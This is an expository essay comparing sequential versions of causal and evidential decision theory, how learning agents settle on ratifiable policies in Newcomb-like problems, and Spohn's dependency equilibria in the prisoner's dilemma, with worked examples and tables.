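Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, consider an agent that acts, observes the result and acts again, for a fixed number of steps. A hidden state, such as the contents of a box, may influence both what the agent does and what it observes. A policy tells the agent what to do after each possible history. Write h for the history so far, e for the next observation and u(e) for its utility. The value of act a under a policy is then

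V(h, a) = Σ P_a(e | h) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)],

where V(h, a, e) is the value of following the policy from then on. The agent works backwards from the last step, so it never plans on a later act that it would reject when the time came.

In CDT, P_a(e | h) is the probability of e after an intervention on the next act. EDT has two natural extensions. Action-evidential decision theory conditions on the next act alone, while policy-evidential decision theory also conditions on everything the agent would do later under its policy.

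Everitt and colleagues apply all three theories to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent starts out 50% confident that the box contains the million.

| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
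| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The two evidential theories assign different values to looking and then taking one box. Choosing to look is no evidence about the contents, so an action-evidential agent expects to find the million half the time. A policy-evidential agent already counts its later one-boxing as evidence and expects to find the million 99% of the time. But it can't carry out this policy, because once it sees the million it prefers to take both boxes. Both evidential agents therefore avoid looking and take one box. The causal agent takes both boxes and doesn't care whether it looks.

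CDT has no separate policy version. Everitt and colleagues prove that the next observation has the same probability whether one intervenes on all the agent's future acts or only on the next one. Interventions on acts after that affect only later events, so they drop out of the sum for this probability.

### A choice that does nothing

Everitt and colleagues also find that the two evidential theories recommend different acts in the following case. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. Half of all people have it, and it lowers their utility by 10 unless they pay a doctor to remove it, which lowers their utility by 4. An infected person who doesn't see the doctor has a 20% chance of meeting a kitten, and an uninfected person always meets one. Petting the kitten adds 1 unit of utility, but 80% of infected people pet it and only 20% of uninfected people do, so both evidential agents would refuse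 to pet it.

The action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so it goes, accepting the loss of 4. The policy-evidential agent values skipping at about −3.5, so it doesn't go. Its value is higher because it treats the fact that it wouldn't pet a kitten as evidence of good health.

This difference depends on a choice that has no consequences. The formal model requires an act at every step, so infected people who meet no kitten still choose between two options that do nothing, and they pick each one half the time. Only half of them therefore act as the policy says. Imagine 1,000 infected and 1,000 uninfected people who all skip the doctor:

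| People whose acts fit the policy | With the idle choice | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, no kitten | 400 | 800 |
| Infected, refuse to pet | 40 | 40 |
| Uninfected, refuse to pet | 800 | 800 |
| Share infected | 35.5% | 51.2% |
| Value of skipping the doctor | −3.5 | −5.1 |

Without the idle choice, the policy-evidential agent also goes to the doctor. Dohrn's average had a similar flaw, since it changed when Paul distinguished more ways of not pressing the button.

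The updateless form of EDT fixes this by conditioning on the agent's rule itself, rather than on whether the agent's acts happen to fit the rule. If 20% of infected people and 80% of uninfected people have the rule "don't pet", someone with that rule has a 20% chance of infection. Skipping the doctor is then worth −2, which supports the original verdict with or without the idle choice.

### What a variant has to specify

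The proof that CDT has only one sequential version assumes that later acts have no bearing on the next observation. Variants that recommend one-boxing can violate this assumption. If a logical node has an arrow to the prediction, setting the agent's later output changes what the agent should expect to see when it looks into the box. An FDT agent that supposes the rule "take one box whatever you see" expects to find the million 99% of the time. Unlike the policy-evidential agent, it can keep to this rule, because it doesn't condition on what it sees. It therefore expects $990,000 whether or not it looks. In Spohn's variant, a single decision made before the prediction could settle both steps. The reduced graph would then contain a shadow arrow from the later choice of boxes to the earlier observation.

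Dohrn's variant needs a rule for which credences the agent uses when it plans ahead. In the kitten case, the credence in the parasite is 4/9 conditional on petting and 1/21 conditional on refusing. The fictive credence is the average of these, about 0.25, while the agent's real credence after meeting the kitten is 1/6. The agent will pet the kitten with either credence. But skipping the doctor is worth about −4.9 if the agent evaluates the later step with the fictive credence and −4.4 if it uses the real one, so with a doctor's fee of 4.6, whether it should see the doctor depends on which credence it uses. Dohrn restricts fictive credences to a single decision, which suggests planning with the real ones.

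Anyone using a causal variant must also decide what belongs in the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that one can move all the uncertainty out of the hidden state and treat it as chance in the observations without changing the probability of any history. The evidential agents' choices stay the same, but the causal agent's values become identical to the action-evidential agent's, so it would take one box in Newcomb's problem. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for dividing the uncertainty between the hidden state and chance in the observations.

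Spohn's variant also needs a rule for agents with several decision nodes. In 2012, Spohn wrote of this rule, "I don't know, and I think nobody knows," though he did sketch a procedure. At the last decision node, the agent maximises expected utility. It then moves back one node, treats the later choice as settled, and picks the best strategy it can carry out. It repeats this until it reaches the present.

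This procedure resembles "sophisticated choice", in which an agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. Since one decision may govern several acts, it also includes some "resolute choice", in which an agent adopts a plan and carries it out without reconsidering. The two can conflict when the agent is able to look into Newcomb's box. If one early decision settles both whether to look and which boxes to take, the agent can look, take one box and expect $990,000. If the agent leaves the choice of boxes until after it has looked, the choice comes too late to influence the prediction, and taking both is better. A complete rule would have to specify when an agent can settle more than its next act. Spohn's 2025 rule for foreseen changes in the decision situation addresses a related problem.

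### What a learner finds out

Bell and colleagues study learning when rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its acts. A policy here assigns a probability to each available act. In one of their examples, a self-driving car that drives carefully on randomly chosen days will probably have fewer accidents on those days. But if everyone knows that the car is always careful, other drivers may cut in front of it, making its journeys much longer.

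The agents in their study are value-based learners. Such an agent keeps an estimate of the reward for each act, adjusts it after each trial, and increasingly picks the act with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and a full opaque box is worth 10. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. The expected rewards are

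One box: 10p

Two boxes: 10p + 5

The policy earns p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p on average, so the best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But at every value of p, the learner finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. If its policy settles, it ends up always taking both and earning 5.

Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose the learner's policy converges, its estimates become accurate for every act, and it ends up choosing only acts with the highest estimates. Then the policy it converges to is ratifiable, meaning that every act it still chooses has the highest expected reward given that policy. They also prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the rewards and the course of events depend continuously on the policy.

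The learner may never reach such a policy, though. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that always picks the act it currently rates highest, apart from occasional random trials, never mixes the two equally, so its policy can't settle. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which even learners that mix their acts more smoothly almost surely never settle. A learner that explores too little may instead keep taking one box forever because it never finds out what taking both would pay.

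None of the variants describes this learner in general. The learner compares acts while its policy, and therefore the chance of a one-boxing prediction, stays the same. Plain CDT makes the same comparison if the agent updates its credences as its policy changes. Yudkowsky's and Barnett's variants, and Spohn's for an early decision, let the prediction change with the supposed choice, so they recommend taking one box where the learner ends up taking two.

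Dohrn's variant agrees with the learner in Newcomb's problem but not in a version of Death in Damascus that Bell and colleagues also test. In this version, meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5, meeting him in Damascus pays 0, and avoiding him pays 10. The ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, which earns about 6.7 on average. In their simulations, learners reliably settled on this policy if they reduced their random mixing slowly enough. Dohrn's average would give each prediction a credence of one half, making Aleppo worth 7.5 and Damascus worth 5. An agent that followed Dohrn's variant would therefore always go to Aleppo, meet Death there, and earn 5.

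The learner's behaviour also depends on what the predictor predicts. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. The reward then depends only on the act, so this is an ordinary learning problem. With a 90% accurate predictor, the learner will find that taking only one box pays far more on average, and will learn to do that.

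Other learners assign values to whole policies instead of single acts. According to earlier work that Bell and colleagues cite, they usually learn the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, this policy agrees with FDT and policy-based CDT. But such a learner could discover that smoking is harmless in the medical case, because its own gene stays the same whichever policy it tries. So what it learns by experimenting on itself may differ from what EDT would infer from statistics about other people.

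These results don't tell us whether Oesterheld's single-decision theorem about overseers also holds for learners.

### Cooperating with a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, uses, each player receives:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
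| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so plain CDT recommends it. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of acts in which neither player can do better by changing only their own act. Each player then gets 1, though each would get 2 if both cooperated.

Yudkowsky argues that you should cooperate if the other player is running the same computation as you. Both acts then depend on a single logical node. Setting it to "cooperate" gives each player a payoff of 2, and setting it to "defect" gives each player 1. Everitt and colleagues note that their own causal models omit this connection between the acts because it isn't causal.

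The argument for cooperating fails at a lower error rate than the argument for one-boxing. Suppose the other player is an inexact copy who matches your act with probability m, whichever act you choose. Cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth 3(1 − m) + m = 3 − 2m, so cooperating is better only if m is above 0.75. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is better even if the predictor is right only slightly more than half the time.

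A value-based learner may defect even against a copy. If both players independently cooperate with probability p, cooperating earns 2p and defecting earns 1 + 2p, so a learner whose policy settles ends up always defecting. This agrees with Bell and colleagues' observation that, in a symmetric game against an opponent who follows the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium if both players use it. But if the copies' acts always match, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, so the learner comes to cooperate.

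### Spohn's dependency equilibria

Yudkowsky assumes a link between the players. Spohn asks more generally which beliefs two rational players could share about each other's acts. He had the idea about twenty years before publishing it in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), but at first put it aside because he doubted it made sense.

A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over the players' acts. For each player, every act with positive probability must have the highest expected utility conditional on that act. In a Nash equilibrium the players' acts are probabilistically independent, but here they may be correlated. For example, Ann and Bob might share these credences:

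| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Ann defects | 1/8 | 3/8 |

If Ann cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability 3/4, and if she defects, he cooperates with probability 1/4. Her expected payoffs are

Cooperate: 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5

Defect: 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5

The same holds for Bob, so this is a dependency equilibrium. Both players expect more than the 1 they get in the Nash equilibrium. The chance of matching is 0.75, the same chance at which an agent facing an inexact copy becomes indifferent.

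This example belongs to a family with one equilibrium for each number x from 0 to 1. The probability that both players cooperate is x(1 + x)/2, and the probability that both defect is (1 − x)(2 − x)/2. Each of the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates has probability x(1 − x)/2. Each player's expected payoff is 1 + x. At x = 0 both certainly defect, which is the Nash equilibrium, and at x = 1 both certainly cooperate.

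If cooperation is certain, defecting has probability zero, so probabilities conditional on it are undefined. Spohn therefore approaches this case through distributions in which every outcome has positive probability. Suppose Ann and Bob almost always cooperate, both defect with a tiny probability, and act differently from each other with a much smaller one. Cooperating is then worth almost 2 and defecting almost 1, and this remains true as the small probabilities shrink to zero.

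Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium already allowed players' acts to be correlated. Suppose a mediator draws an outcome at random and privately tells each player their part in it. The players are in equilibrium if neither would gain by disobeying. If the mediator draws from the table above and tells Ann to cooperate, she is then 75% confident that Bob will cooperate. If that credence stays fixed, defecting is worth 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5, which is more than cooperating is worth, so she would disobey. In a dependency equilibrium, her credence about Bob changes with the act she considers.

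Spohn recognised that this looks like causal nonsense, since Ann's act would apparently have to influence Bob's while Bob's influenced hers. He answers that the players' decisions may have a common cause. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus give an example in a later manuscript whose main title is also *Dependency Equilibria*. Two criminals have worked together for years before the police put them in separate cells. Their beliefs and desires have influenced each other over those years, so each prisoner's decision may be informative about the other's.

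A two-boxer can accept this history and still recommend defecting, because nothing Ann does in her cell will change Bob's decision. Spohn says that players are free either to break the connection and defect or to maintain it and cooperate. Maintaining it is rational only if Ann may treat her present choice as evidence about Bob, which is the point in dispute in Newcomb's problem.

Spohn also compares his theory with the "mirror principle" that people in the same decision situation act in the same way. If Ann and Bob believe this, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are possible, and both prefer mutual cooperation. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument about copies. Spohn agrees with the conclusion but finds the argument too quick, because mutual defection also satisfies the mirror principle and it is unclear how to apply the principle when the players' situations differ. Yudkowsky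 offers a theory of choice to support the step to cooperation, but it still needs an account of which dissimilar players share a computation.

### Too many equilibria?

Some dependency equilibria in the prisoner's dilemma give the players different expected payoffs. In one, there is a one-third probability that both players cooperate, a one-third probability that both defect, and a one-third probability that Ann defects while Bob cooperates. Ann's expected payoff is 2 given either of her acts, and Bob's is 1 given either of his.

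In general, the number of dependency equilibria grows quickly with the size of the game. If every act has positive probability, each player's acts must all have the same conditional expected utility, and the probabilities must add up to 1. Spohn and colleagues count the resulting equations:

| Game | Probabilities to determine | Equations | Left undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, two acts each | 4 | 3 | 1 |
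| Three players, two acts each | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Two players, ten acts each | 100 | 19 | 81 |

Nash equilibria, by contrast, are usually isolated points. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) describes a "substantial dimensional gap" between the two concepts and studies equilibria that lie between them. These equilibria take into account only the dependencies encoded in a graph with one node for each player. This restriction can reduce the number of equilibria in larger games, but someone has to justify the graph. It doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, where the graph can only link the two players or leave them unlinked.

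Mathematicians now study the equations themselves, whose solutions form the Spohn variety. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025) describes software that computes these equations for a given game. Cases in which some acts have probability zero, such as cooperation with certainty, are harder. *Dependency equilibria* (2024) proposes two alternative definitions for such cases and proves that every Nash equilibrium lies on the Spohn variety. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) notes that a slightly stricter definition in the literature excludes some Nash equilibria. But under Spohn's own definition, every Nash equilibrium of a game with two players and two acts each is also a dependency equilibrium.

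Spohn and colleagues prove two results about which outcomes can be dependency equilibria. In a dependency equilibrium, each player's expected payoff is at least what they could guarantee themselves whatever the others did. Any outcome that is at least as good for every player as some dependency equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, which is why mutual cooperation is one in the prisoner's dilemma.

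These limits still allow some very bad equilibria. Suppose two players each choose high or low. They get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if they differ. If each is certain that the other's choice will differ from their own, both acts have an expected payoff of zero. The players are then in a dependency equilibrium in which they always get nothing.

Telling players to choose an equilibrium that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off would select cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it wouldn't settle how to divide a sum of money. Suppose a proposer can split $4 equally or keep $3 and offer $1, and neither player gets anything if the responder rejects the split. In Spohn and colleagues' simplified version, the only Nash equilibrium is the unequal split, which the responder accepts. The equal split is also a dependency equilibrium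 if the responder would reject the unequal one with a probability of at least one third. Neither split is better for both players. Spohn and colleagues acknowledge that choosing among equilibria, already a large problem for Nash equilibria, looks "still more pressing" for dependency equilibria.

The objection is serious for anyone who wants to predict how people will play or advise both players at once. It matters less to a single EDT agent that already has definite credences about the other player, since that agent can compare its acts. But the agent still needs a reason to have those credences, and a dependency equilibrium doesn't supply one. Yudkowsky's shared computation and Spohn's common cause are attempts to supply that reason.

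Spohn and colleagues also model players who revise their credences as they deliberate. These revisions need not converge, but if they do, they converge to a dependency equilibrium. Two of the three processes they study adjust the probabilities of each player's acts separately, which can gradually destroy the correlation that allowed the players to cooperate. The third avoids this by adjusting the probabilities of combinations of the players' acts.

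*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) connects dependency equilibria with research on multi-agent learning. It proves that every dependency equilibrium can be restated as a "correlated embedded equilibrium", a concept from its own theory. In the proof, the players receive messages drawn from the equilibrium distribution. If a player considers a different act, it uses the equilibrium's conditional probabilities to predict what the others will do. The result doesn't imply that agents will learn to cooperate, since mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium.

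*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends dependency equilibria to games in which players have private information, but extending them to games with several moves remains an open problem. Spohn and colleagues consider only games in which each player chooses once, without seeing the others' choices, so their example about dividing $4 must leave out that the responder sees the offer before replying.
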